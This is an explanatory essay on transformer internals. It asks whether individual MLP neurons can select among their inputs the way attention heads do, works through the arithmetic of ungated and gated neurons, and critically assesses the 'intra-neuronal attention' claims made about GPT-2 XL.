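# Whether single neurons in language models select among their inputs

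## What a neuron computes, and four meanings of selection

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between the words of a text, selecting for each text which words to draw on. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each word separately, through thousands of small units called neurons. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out from a trained network's internals how it produces its output, have put a lot of effort into finding out what individual neurons respond to. Whether a single neuron can also select among its inputs, somewhat as an attention layer does, is a less familiar question. Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) ask it about GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model, in *Intra-neuronal attention within language models*. They named the effect they were looking for "intra-neuronal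 attention", after attention layers.

Whether a neuron selects among its inputs depends heavily on what "select" and "input" mean. Both terms are easier to define once we know the parts of the model.

### Tokens and the residual stream

A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it looks up an embedding, a vector (list of numbers) learned in training. The vector has hundreds of components in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. It passes through a stack of blocks, each made of an attention layer followed by an MLP layer, and each layer adds its output to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last block, the model turns the vector into probabilities for the next token.

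Each position in the text has one such vector. It starts as the embedding of the token at that position, and a few layers later it may also contain a good deal of information about the neighbouring tokens.

### How attention selects

An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel. From the vector at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It scores each pair of positions by multiplying the query of one with the key of the other, component by component, and summing. In the notation of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the whole operation is

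Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all positions, and d is the length of a key. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head's output at a position is the average of the values, weighted in this way. In GPT-style models a mask removes later positions, so a head can draw only on the current token and those before it.

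Suppose three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the division by √d. Their weights come out at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Now change the third token, so that its score rises from 0 to 3. The weights become 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. Nothing about the first two tokens has changed, and yet they have lost most of their share, because the weights compete for a fixed total. This is why "selection" is a fair word for what a head does: the weights depend on the text at hand, and more for one position means less for the others. (Some newer designs add a gate on the head's output, which, as *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) explains, lets a head contribute almost nothing at all. Inside the head the weights still sum to one.)

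The word "weight" has two meanings here, which causes confusion later. Training fixes the weights in the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, but the model computes new attention weights for every text.

### The ungated neuron

An MLP layer has no counterpart to the scoring of pairs. Vaswani and colleagues describe it as a network "applied to each position separately and identically". The older kind of neuron in such a layer, which is the kind in GPT-2, computes

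activation = f(w·x + b)

Here x is the residual-stream vector at one position, w is a list of weights with one entry per component of x, and b is a constant called the bias. The dot product w·x multiplies each component of x by its weight and adds the results. Training fixes w and b. The function f is nonlinear and also fixed. The original transformer used ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. GPT-2 uses GELU, which *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) gives as f(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. GELU behaves like a smoothed ReLU, but dips slightly below zero for moderately negative sums.

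The neuron then multiplies a second fixed vector, its output direction, by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Its output is therefore always a multiple of that one vector, however many components went into its input.

Suppose a neuron has three inputs, weights (2, −1, 0.5) and bias −1. If x is (1, 0.5, 2), the weighted sum is 2 − 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, adding the bias gives 1.5, and GELU returns 1.40. If x is (0.2, 1, 1), the sum is 0.4 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.1, adding the bias gives −1.1, and GELU returns −0.15. With an output direction of (0, 1, −1), the neuron adds (0, 1.40, −1.40) to the residual stream in the first case and (0, −0.15, 0.15) in the second. Loosely speaking, the neuron is on for the first input and nearly off for the second. Its weights are the same for both, so in either case an extra unit of the first component raises the weighted sum by 2, and two extra units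 of the second component cancel that increase.

The model normalises x before it reaches a neuron, and this normalisation does depend on the text. Elhage and colleagues show that, apart from fixed operations that can be folded into the weights, normalisation multiplies the whole vector by one number. This can make every component count for more or less, but it doesn't change the proportions between them.

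### The gated neuron

Many later models use a different unit. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, took a gating mechanism from earlier language models and put it in place of the first half of the MLP layer. For a single neuron, in the version known as SwiGLU and with biases left out, the formula is

activation = Swish(w_gate·x) × (w_in·x)

with Swish(z) = z·sigmoid(z), where sigmoid squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Swish looks much like GELU, and the variant GEGLU uses GELU in its place. What is new is the multiplication. The neuron takes two weighted sums of the same vector, and the size of one scales the other. Llama and OLMo use SwiGLU and Gemma uses GEGLU, according to Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*; *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) adds PaLM and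 Qwen to the SwiGLU list. The extra weight vector costs parameters, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the comparison with ungated layers fair.

Gerstner and Schütze point out that when the gate's sum is strongly positive, the activation takes the sign of the other sum. A gated neuron can therefore add its output direction to the stream in one context and subtract a large amount of it in another. An ungated GELU neuron can subtract only a small amount, because GELU's output never falls far below zero.

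### Two things that go by the name of input

A neuron's inputs might be the components of the vector it reads at one position, of which there are 1,600 in GPT-2 XL. Selecting among these would mean giving some of them more influence on the sum. The inputs might also be the millions of tokens the neuron processes over a corpus, each in its own context. The neuron would select among those by activating for some and staying near zero for others. Gurnee and colleagues make a similar distinction between studying a neuron through its activations on many inputs and studying it through its weights.

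An attention head weighs the positions of the current text against one another. An MLP neuron has access to other positions only through what attention has already written into the residual stream at its own position. Elhage and colleagues show this exactly for a model with one block, ignoring biases and normalisation. The neuron's sum w·x splits into a part from the token's own embedding and, for each head, a part from the other tokens, each multiplied by the attention weight that the head gave it. Those attention weights determine all the selection between positions, and the neuron only adds the parts together.

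*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with an invented example. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer takes the combined embeddings as input and raises the score of "Prize". Anyone who recorded only the neuron would find that it activates for "Peace" after "Nobel" but not for "Peace" elsewhere, and might credit it with picking out the earlier word, although the attention head did that.

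A neuron in one MLP layer connects to a neuron in the next indirectly, through the stream. The earlier neuron writes its output direction into the stream, and the later one reads the stream through w. The dot product of that direction with w measures how strongly the first neuron feeds the second. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights, and they also stay the same from text to text.

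### Comparing vectors and interfering with neurons

Much of the evidence on single neurons relies on a few standard measurements. Cosine similarity says how closely two vectors point the same way:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Pichat and colleagues apply it to token embeddings, as a stand-in for closeness in meaning. Gerstner and Schütze apply it to a neuron's weight vectors, to see whether the neuron writes something like what it reads. They also give a small example worth keeping in mind: (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0 with each other, but each has a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1). Two vectors can both resemble a third and have nothing in common with each other.

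Ablation replaces a neuron's activation with a value that carries no information about the current text, and measures how much worse the model does. The value may be zero, the neuron's average, or an activation taken at random from another text, and the choice affects the result. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that later layers would have used. Spoofing occurs when the replacement value acts as a signal of its own, perhaps one that fits badly with the rest of the stream, and causes errors in later layers. For example, if a neuron's activation is usually near 2, setting it to 0 removes the neuron's information but also gives later layers an unusual value. Li and Janson therefore search for the constant that does the least harm and count only the harm that remains.

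Activation patching is more targeted. Heimersheim and Nanda describe running a model on "The Louvre is in", saving an activation, and pasting it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", that activation carries information about which landmark the text mentions. Both prompts are in English and call for a location, so the method doesn't detect components that handle only those facts.

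The direction of copying also matters. Pasting an activation from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while pasting a corrupted activation into an intact run tests whether the original is necessary. The two tests can give different results. If the model needs two components together, both are necessary, but restoring only one does not bring the behaviour back. If either component is enough on its own, the behaviour survives when only one is corrupted.

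### Four meanings of selection

*Fixed weighting* is selection only in the sense that training has given some components of x larger weights than others. The toy neuron above weights the first component twice as strongly as the second, and with the opposite sign, in every text it processes. One can establish this from the weights alone. Every neuron with unequal weights has this property, so we learn very little by finding it. Pichat and colleagues describe connection weights of this sort as a kind of attention between neurons (their "w-effect"), which seems a stretch, because the weights in an attention head change with the text and these are fixed.

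*Response selectivity* concerns tokens rather than components. A neuron has it if it activates for some tokens or contexts and not for others. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. (By the argument above, some attention head must have moved the information about the comma to the current position.) The evidence for response selectivity is a clear gap, measured over a corpus, between the neuron's activations on one category of tokens or contexts and its activations on everything else. The gap has to exceed a chance baseline, which is the gap expected if categories and activations were unrelated. One way to estimate this baseline is to shuffle the category labels among the tokens.

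Pichat and colleagues' intra-neuronal attention is a claim of *activation-range selection*, a more demanding kind of selection. Here a neuron activates for several categories and separates them by how strongly it activates. For example, it might activate between 1 and 2 for month names and between 3 and 4 for city names. This would be useful in a neuron that responds to unrelated things, as many probably do if models store more features than they have neurons (known as superposition). Showing it would require finding ranges that each hold mostly one kind of token, again by more than chance. A difference in average activation would not be enough, since two categories can have different averages and still overlap almost entirely. Even if such ranges exist, the model might not use them. To test this, one could patch the activation from the month range to the city range and look for a matching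 change in the predictions.

*Input-dependent gating* is the meaning closest to what an attention head does. One part of the input determines whether, or how strongly, another part affects the neuron's activation. In an example from Gerstner and Schütze, a gated neuron reads the direction for the word "review" through w_in and a direction meaning "verb expected next" through w_gate, and it strengthens "review" when the text calls for a verb. The evidence for this kind of selection is an interaction, in which varying one part of the input changes the effect of another part that is held fixed. With w_in = (2, −1, 0) and w_gate = (0, 0, 1), the input (1, 0.5, 3) gives an activation of 4.29, while (1, 0.5, −3) gives −0.21. The first two components are the same in both inputs, but changing the third nearly removes their effect. The gating is recomputed for each input, as attention is, but the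 parts of the input don't compete for shares of a fixed total as they do in attention.

The border between gated and ungated neurons is less sharp than the two formulas suggest. GELU multiplies z by Φ(z), which runs from 0 to 1, so Φ(z) could be called a gate on z. *Attention as Activation* (2020), which proposes a unit combining activation functions with attention, makes this point about activation functions in general. It adds that the gate in an activation function depends on a single number, while the gate in an attention mechanism depends on a wider context. An ungated neuron can scale its own total, but only by an amount that depends on that total alone.

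## What one neuron can select in principle

An ungated neuron's activation depends on its input only through one number, the weighted sum z = w·x + b. Most of what such a neuron can and cannot select follows from that. Suppose one component of x rises slightly while the others stay put. By the chain rule, the activation changes at the rate

sensitivity to xᵢ = f′(z) · wᵢ

where f′(z) is the slope of the nonlinear function f at z. The slope depends on the text, but it is the same for every component. Divide the sensitivity to one component by the sensitivity to another and the slope cancels, leaving the ratio of two trained weights. So the neuron can turn all its sensitivities up or down together, even to zero, but it can't become more sensitive to one component relative to another.

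For the toy neuron with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and bias −1, the first input gave z = 1.5, where GELU has a slope of 1.13, so the sensitivities are (2.25, −1.13, 0.56). The second input gave z = −1.1, where the slope is −0.10, so the sensitivities are (−0.21, 0.10, −0.05). The second set is less than a tenth the size of the first, and its signs are reversed because GELU slopes downward below about −0.75. Both sets are in the proportion 2 to −1 to 0.5.

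An ungated neuron therefore cannot respond to x₁ and ignore x₂ when a third component is high, then do the reverse when it is low. That would require the ratio of its sensitivities to x₁ and x₂ to go from infinity to zero. An attention head does not have this restriction. In the earlier three-token example, changing the third token reduced the ratio of the first token's weight to the third's from 7.4 to 0.37.

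The limit applies to the vector that arrives at the neuron, whose contents earlier attention heads can still change from text to text.

### What a gate adds

For a gated neuron, write u = w_gate·x and v = w_in·x, so that the activation is g(u)·v, with g standing for Swish or GELU. The product rule gives two terms:

sensitivities = g(u) · w_in + g′(u) · v · w_gate

The list of sensitivities is a mixture of the two fixed weight vectors. The amounts of each, g(u) and g′(u)·v, change separately with the input, so the proportions of the mixture depend on the text.

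The gated neuron from earlier has w_in = (2, −1, 0) and w_gate = (0, 0, 1). With the input (0.25, 0.5, 3), v is 0, u is 3, and the sensitivities are (5.72, −2.86, 0), so only the first two components matter. With the input (1, 0.5, 0), v is 1.5, u is 0, and the sensitivities are (0, 0, 0.75), so only the third matters. The neuron therefore changes the relative weights of its inputs, which no ungated neuron can do.

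This selection is also quite limited. The neuron's sensitivities to the first two components of x stay in the ratio 2 to −1, because both components enter only through w_in. In general, the sensitivities lie in the plane that w_in and w_gate span, however many thousands of components x has. If the two vectors are parallel, the sensitivities lie on a line and their ratios are fixed. An attention head over a thousand positions, by contrast, can shift its weight among all of them.

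The two-term formula is older than transformers. Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016) introduced gated linear units in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* and gave the version of the formula in which the gate is a plain sigmoid. They were mainly interested in training, because the first term lets the training signal pass through an open gate without shrinking. They also described the gates as letting the model select relevant words or features. That description was reasonable for words as well as features, because each unit in their network took in several neighbouring words, whereas a gated neuron in a transformer takes in one position.

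If we drop the nonlinearity, the activation is u·v and the sensitivities are u·w_in + v·w_gate. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2025) studies layers of this kind. It reports that they perform competitively and that one can use the weights alone to analyse what they compute, which is hard when the layer includes a nonlinear function.

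With Swish or GELU, the gate never closes perfectly. At u = −1, Swish returns −0.27, so the neuron passes v at reduced size and with its sign reversed. Gerstner and Schütze note that a neuron which normally strengthens a direction will then weaken it. How often trained gated neurons behave like clean switches is an empirical question.

### What normalisation changes

Both results take x to be the normalised vector that the neuron reads. They hold only approximately if x is the raw residual stream.

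If a stream has two components, (3, 4), and normalisation divides by the vector's length, which is 5, the neuron receives (0.6, 0.8). If the second component rises to 6, the length becomes 6.7 and the neuron receives (0.45, 0.89). The sum for a neuron with weights (1, 0) therefore drops from 0.6 to 0.45, even though its weight on the second component is zero.

For a raw vector r, differentiating through the division gives an ungated neuron the sensitivities

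(f′(z) / ‖r‖) · (w − (w·r / ‖r‖²) r)

The bracket contains the fixed vector w minus the part of w that points along r. That part varies with the text, so the ratios are no longer exactly constant. The length of that part divided by the length of w is the absolute cosine between w and r, so if the cosine is 0.1, the correction is a tenth as long as w. (Full layer normalisation also subtracts the mean, which replaces w with another fixed vector but doesn't change the argument.) For a gated neuron, the mixture includes r as a third direction, alongside w_in and w_gate.

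So the components do compete somewhat, since a large one shrinks the rest. But the division is the same for every neuron at that position, so it would be odd to credit it to any one of them.

### Small circuits with one neuron

Fixed ratios still leave room for useful behaviour. For inputs a and b that are each 0 or 1, the neuron

ReLU(a + b − 1)

returns 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise, which is the logical AND. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, start from this gate, and *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) extends it to k inputs by setting the bias to −(k − 1). With GELU the gate is approximate. Feeding GELU ten times the sum and dividing the result by ten brings it within 0.04 of ReLU everywhere, by a bound in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023).

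An AND neuron passes the interaction test for input-dependent gating. Changing a from 0 to 1 raises the activation from 0 to 1 when b is 1 but has no effect when b is 0. The slope f′(z) allows this silencing. When the neuron is active, it is necessarily equally sensitive to a and b.

The gate can fail when inputs are not limited to 0 and 1. With a = 2 and b = 0, the sum is again 2 and the neuron returns 1, although b is absent. The neuron's output depends only on the total, so one strong input has the same effect as two moderate ones. Anyone searching a trained model for AND neurons, for example in its recall of facts, has to rule out the possibility that one strong input is enough to activate the neuron.

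A layer also doesn't need a separate neuron for each AND. Hänni and colleagues show that if few inputs are active at a time, each neuron can detect whether at least two inputs from a random subset are on. A later readout then recovers the AND of a particular pair by averaging the outputs of the neurons whose subsets include both inputs, so no single neuron represents the pair.

An ungated neuron can also let a control signal block another signal, as long as the other signal has a known maximum. Let s lie between 0 and 5 and let c be 0 or 1:

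ReLU(s − 5c)

With s = 3, the neuron returns 3 when c is 0 and returns 0 when c is 1. If s exceeds its bound and reaches 8, the neuron returns 3 even when c is 1, which should block the signal. If c is 0.5, the neuron subtracts 2.5 from the signal, so 3 becomes 0.5 and 2 becomes 0. A half-open multiplicative gate would instead halve them to 1.5 and 1.

In *The Quarks of Attention*, Baldi and Vershynin classify attention mechanisms by where the controlling signal comes from, what it acts on, and whether it adds or multiplies, which makes 18 combinations. Blocking a signal with a large negative input is one of the additive mechanisms. Ordinary neurons can already do it, but it offers no direct way to amplify a signal. Multiplication goes beyond what they call the standard model of a neuron. A gated neuron can do things that an ungated one can't, but it also has a second input vector, and the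 gain they prove is proportionate to the added parameters. Gating one threshold unit by another with the same inputs doubles both the number of parameters and the number of bits needed to specify which function the pair computes.

### Help from the residual stream

The larger of two values looks like a clear case of selection, and it takes one ungated neuron:

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y)

If x = 7 and y = 4, the neuron returns 3 and the sum is 7. If x = 2 and y = 4, the neuron returns 0 and the sum is 4. The sum depends only on x when x is larger and only on y when y is larger. The neuron alone cannot switch between inputs this way, because its sensitivities to x and y are equal and opposite whenever it is active. The switch also requires adding y, which the residual stream carries past the MLP layer unchanged. The neuron adds only the excess of x over y, so its activation would also be 3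 if x = 103 and y = 100.

*Towards Lower Bounds on the Depth of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) uses three neurons for the same job in a network without a residual stream. Two of them only carry y through, by computing ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y) = y.

*A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (2026) cites a proof that no network with a single hidden ReLU layer, however wide, computes the maximum of three numbers exactly. Adding a residual stream doesn't change this, since a pair of extra neurons can always reproduce it. The known solution was to compare the inputs in pairs and keep the larger of each, using one layer per round. *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (2026) now proves that two hidden layers suffice for any number of inputs, and Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, gives an argument for six inputs that a reader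 can follow by hand. These are exact results about ReLU networks without normalisation. An approximate maximum may take less computation, but one neuron still doesn't pick the largest of several inputs.

A choice between x and y under a separate control c takes one gated neuron:

y + c·(x − y)

The gate reads c, the other weight vector reads x − y, and the neuron writes into the direction that holds y, so it again adds a difference to the y already in the stream. With x = 7 and y = 4, the result is 7 for c = 1, 4 for c = 0, and 5.5 for c = 0.5. Swish needs adjusted weights, such as a gate weight of 10 and an output weight of 0.1, which turn c = 1 into 0.99995 and leave c = 0 at exactly 0.

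If c is always 0 or 1 and the difference never exceeds some bound M, two ungated neurons can replace the gated one:

y + ReLU(x − y − M(1 − c)) − ReLU(y − x − M(1 − c))

When c is 1, the first neuron is active for positive differences and the second for negative ones. When c is 0, the large subtraction sets both neurons to zero. With M = 10 and the same x and y, c = 1 gives 7 and c = 0 gives 4, as before. Setting c to 0.5 also gives 4, whereas the gated neuron gave a blend.

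*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* covers the case with no help from the stream, where choosing between two vectors of d components takes 2d + 2 ungated neurons, or four for single numbers. It also builds an approximate product of two numbers from four GELU neurons, using GELU's curvature near zero. Liu (2026), in *MLP 1 -- Gating is good for polynomials*, describes the same idea informally. If two ungated neurons have slightly different weights, subtracting one from the other gives roughly the input multiplied by a gate. All these constructions show that the fixed-ratio limit applies to a single neuron and that a few neurons together can get around it.

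The number of neurons used to select an input grows with the number of options. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) includes a ReLU layer that uses 2n neurons to select one of n inputs by index.

### A neuron rewritten as an attention head

*Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (Huben and Morris, 2023) seems to settle the matter the other way, by proving that an ungated neuron can be an attention head. The neuron uses SiLU, also called Swish, and the head has internal dimension 1, so each query, key and value is a single number.

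The head needs an unusual mask. Each token can give weight only to itself and to one extra "bias token", which is the same in every text. Let z be the neuron's weighted sum. The head assigns a score of z to the token itself and 0 to the bias token. (Huben and Morris use 0 and −z, but softmax depends only on the difference.) Softmax turns these into

eᶻ / (eᶻ + 1) = sigmoid(z)  and  1 − sigmoid(z)

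The token itself has value z and the bias token has value 0, so their weighted average is z·sigmoid(z), which is SiLU(z). Multiplying this by the neuron's output direction gives exactly what the neuron adds to the stream.

For z = 2 the weights are 0.88 and 0.12 and the output is 1.76. For z = −2 they are 0.12 and 0.88, and the output is −0.24.

An MLP layer then becomes a sum of attention heads, one per neuron. The proof is exact for SiLU and rescaled versions of it. A rescaled SiLU can stay within 0.0203 of GELU everywhere and can approximate ReLU arbitrarily closely. Huben and Morris hoped that methods for interpreting attention heads would carry over to MLP layers. But the conversion would add 49,152 heads to each layer of GPT-3, which has 96 per layer.

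I don't think the theorem shows that a neuron selects in the way an attention head does. The head in the proof has only two scores, the neuron's own signal z and a constant zero. The softmax divides a fixed total between them, as in ordinary attention, but the zero score belongs to an empty option. The head doesn't select among the components of x, because z has already combined them in fixed proportions before the softmax is applied. It doesn't select among words either, because the mask hides all the other words.

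The score and the value are also the same number. In an ordinary attention head, separate matrices produce them, so a token can receive a high weight whatever content it carries. Here, a signal gets a high weight exactly when it is large and positive. GELU and similar activation functions gate themselves in this sense.

The original gated linear unit of Dauphin and colleagues fits the construction better. If the token has a score of u and a value of v, and the bias token has 0 for both, the head returns sigmoid(u)·v. Here u sets the weight of v, which is computed separately from the same input, but the choice is still between v and 0. SwiGLU has an additional factor of u, so it doesn't fit this simple form.

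Another reason not to treat the equivalence as evidence about trained models is that it holds for every SiLU neuron, even one with random weights. If being rewritable as a head were enough for "attention inside a neuron", every SiLU neuron would have it and there would be nothing to test.

### The layer as a memory

A different comparison with attention concerns the MLP layer as a whole. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the layer, without biases, as

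FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

Each row of K is one neuron's input weights, which they call a key, and the corresponding row of V is that neuron's output direction, which they call a value. The vector x acts as the query. The layer compares x with every key, turns each match into a coefficient (the neuron's activation), and sums the values weighted by these coefficients. Replacing f with softmax gives the formula of an earlier design called a neural memory, which closely resembles attention.

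*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits the idea to the inventors of the transformer. The terms have since changed in meaning. For example, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses "keys" for the activations.

Unlike attention, an MLP layer has the same keys and values for every text, and because it has no softmax, raising one coefficient doesn't lower the others. If three neurons have sums of 2, 1 and 0 and the third rises to 3, ReLU returns 2, 1 and 3, leaving the first two unchanged. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020) distinguishes gating in general from attention in the same way, because a set of gates can all open or all close together.

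Geva and colleagues tested this interpretation on a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, which other researchers had trained on Wikipedia text. They drew ten neurons at random from each layer, found the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each one most, and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns that recurred at least three times. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. Most of the beginnings for one neuron ended in "press", and another neuron's were about television shows. This is evidence of response selectivity, although it covers only each neuron's highest activations, and only one student judged each neuron.

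In these experiments, a typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's neurons. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the layer's total output gave its highest score to a token that no single neuron in the layer scored highest.

So in this picture, the layer selects among neurons, and it does so again for each token. It uses some of its stored output directions strongly and others hardly at all. Each neuron contributes one key, one coefficient and one value, and nothing in the formula makes a neuron select among its own inputs.

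### Reading an activation range downstream

Activation-range selection, which Pichat and colleagues claim occurs, has a different requirement. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, a neuron's activation is between 1 and 2 for months and between 3 and 4 for cities, and that it is 0 for everything else. For the model to treat months and cities differently, a later component has to distinguish a moderate activation from a strong one.

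A later neuron can select the top range with a single ReLU. If a is the first neuron's activation, ReLU(a − 2.5) is 0 for months and ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 for cities. A yes-or-no output takes slightly more computation. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) produces one with two ReLU steps, first y = ReLU(a − 1/4) and then 1 − ReLU(1 − 2y). The result is 0 when a is at most 1/4, 1 when a is at least 3/4, and rises linearly in between.

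The months are harder. A ReLU neuron that reads a can only rise with a or only fall with it, depending on the sign of its weight. To pick out months it would have to rise between 0 and 1 and come down again before 3. Three ReLU neurons can do this together:

ReLU(a − 0.5) − 2·ReLU(a − 1.5) + ReLU(a − 2.5)

The first starts the rise, the second turns it into a fall, and the third levels it off at zero.

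A single gated neuron can select months on its own. Suppose one weight vector computes a, the gate receives 5·(2.5 − a), and the output is divided by 5. The signal then grows with a until the gate closes. A GELU neuron can also select months because GELU dips below zero, so GELU(−a) is slightly negative for months and close to zero elsewhere.

| Reader | a = 0 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 | a = 2 | a = 3 | a = 4 |
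|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ReLU neuron, top range | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Three ReLU neurons, middle range | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| One gated neuron, middle range | 0 | 1.50 | 1.49 | 0.92 | −0.11 | 0.00 |
| One GELU neuron, using the dip | 0 | −0.16 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The GELU loophole is fragile because its signal is small and the first neuron must rest at exactly zero. A GELU neuron can easily rest at −0.17, and the neuron reading it would then return +0.10, which is as large as the signal for months and has the wrong sign. In GPT-2 XL, whose neurons are ungated, reliably reading a middle range would most likely take several later neurons.

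The model's final step offers another way to separate the three ranges. The score of each possible next token is a linear function of a, and the softmax compares the scores. Suppose a continuation suited to months scores a − 0.5, one suited to cities scores 2a − 3, and a third scores 0. The third wins at a = 0, the months continuation wins when a is between 1 and 2, and the cities continuation wins when a is between 3 and 4. However, this method compares several functions of a, and the rest of the model has to supply their constants.

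In a real model, the reader receives a together with everything else in the stream that lies along its input direction, including contributions from hundreds of other active neurons. It receives this total after normalisation. If the stream vector is twice as long in one text as in another, an activation of 3 for a city in the first text contributes as much to the reader's input as an activation of 1.5 for a month in the second.

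## The claim that a neuron performs attention within its own category

In *How Do Artificial Intelligences Think?*, Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2024) give an example of two neurons in the same layer. One responds to weapons, including "gun", "bomb", "grenade", "knife", "mortar" and "cleaver", and the other to kitchen utensils, including "spatula", "colander", "knife", "mortar" and "cleaver". The group treats the tokens that activate a neuron most as a category, and the weapons category has an obvious subset, the three weapons also found in kitchens. The weapons neuron might separate these three from the rest by activating between 3 and 4 for them and between 1 and 2 for the other weapons.

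In the hypothesis of intra-neuronal attention, activation-range selection means that different ranges of a neuron's activation correspond to different parts of one category. The ranges in this example are invented.

Pichat and colleagues looked for the effect in the first two MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, which have 6,400 neurons each. Their data came from Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, who ran the model on passages of 64 tokens in 2023 and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, Pichat's group averaged its activations on each token and kept the 100 tokens with the highest averages, which they call core-tokens.

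Averaging limits what the study could find because it hides how a token's activation varies between appearances. A token with an activation of 6 in a quarter of its appearances and 0 in the rest has the same average as a token whose activation is always 1.5. The core-tokens also cover only the top of a neuron's activation range, so a category whose tokens activate the neuron moderately may be missing from the list.

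### What comes from psychology

Pichat and colleagues take their idea of attention largely from cognitive psychology. Vigilance means watching a stream of events for a rare signal, as a radar operator does. Selective attention means following one source among several, such as one conversation at a noisy party. They place their effect where the two overlap, because they think a neuron both detects a certain kind of token and favours it over others.

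The claim uses the psychologist Gérard Vergnaud's idea of a "concept-in-action", a category that someone has learned to rely on in a task, usually without being able to put it into words. A child might solve subtraction problems correctly by sorting them into types that she couldn't name. For a neuron, the concept-in-action would be a group of tokens that is useful for predicting text, whether or not people have a word for it.

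None of this commits the group to saying that neurons notice or want anything. *How Do Artificial Intelligences Think?* (the three-factor paper) describes psychological concepts as "heuristic or analogical bridges" and warns against anthropomorphising algorithms.

The analogy to human attention is also loose, because human attention exists to handle a limit on how much people can process at once, and a neuron's response to one token doesn't reduce its response to another. Following a conversation at a party means picking out one voice from several heard at the same time, whereas an MLP neuron receives one vector per position. Vigilance is a closer comparison because it concerns events that arrive one after another.

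Even a neuron that responds to one uniform group of tokens and ignores everything else would have a concept-in-action, and that behavior is only response selectivity. The prediction about separate ranges therefore needs a basis other than the concept-in-action.

### The earlier papers

Pichat (2024) began the group's programme with *Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that a psychology of AI has to study neurons as well as outward results such as cognitive biases. Later that year, in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024) called each weight in a neuron's sum an "epistemological selector" because it sets how much one input dimension counts. They described this as "selective categorical attention", although it is only fixed weighting.

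The three-factor paper then divides the weighted sum into parts and gives each a psychological name. For a neuron in the second MLP layer, it writes the sum as Σwⱼxⱼ + b, where xⱼ is the activation of neuron j in the first MLP layer and wⱼ is the strength of the connection. It calls the first-layer neurons precursors. The connection strengths are the virtual weights described earlier, with the normalisation's fixed scaling factors included.

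The formula leaves out part of what the neuron reads. The full sum is

z = b + (Σwⱼxⱼ + r) / s

where s is the number by which normalisation divides the stream at that position, and r is everything that reaches the neuron from other sources, mainly the token's own embedding, its position and the output of two attention layers.

Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues published two more papers in early 2025. *The Process of Categorical Clipping at the Core of the Genesis* looks at which of a precursor's core-tokens are also core-tokens of a neuron in the next layer. If a second-layer neuron adds the weapons neuron to the utensils neuron, it may take "knife", "mortar" and "cleaver" from the weapons category and leave "gun" and "bomb" behind. The paper compares this to cutting a figure out of its background. *Synthetic Categorical Restructuring* applies the idea to whole layers, each of which builds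 new categories out of pieces of the previous layer's categories.

| The group's term | In the formula | What follows from the arithmetic | What needs measuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priming (x-effect) | xⱼ | Raising xⱼ raises z if wⱼ is positive and nothing else changes | Whether the tokens that activate the precursors most also activate the neuron most |
| Inter-categorical attention (w-effect) | wⱼ | A larger wⱼ makes the same xⱼ count for more | Whether strongly connected neurons share more core-tokens |
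| Phasing (Σ-effect) | Σwⱼxⱼ | Positive contributions add up | Whether the top tokens owe their place to several precursors or to one |
| Clipping | Tokens with a high xⱼ and a high z | A new sum can put the same tokens in a new order | Whether the tokens that carry over are unusually alike |
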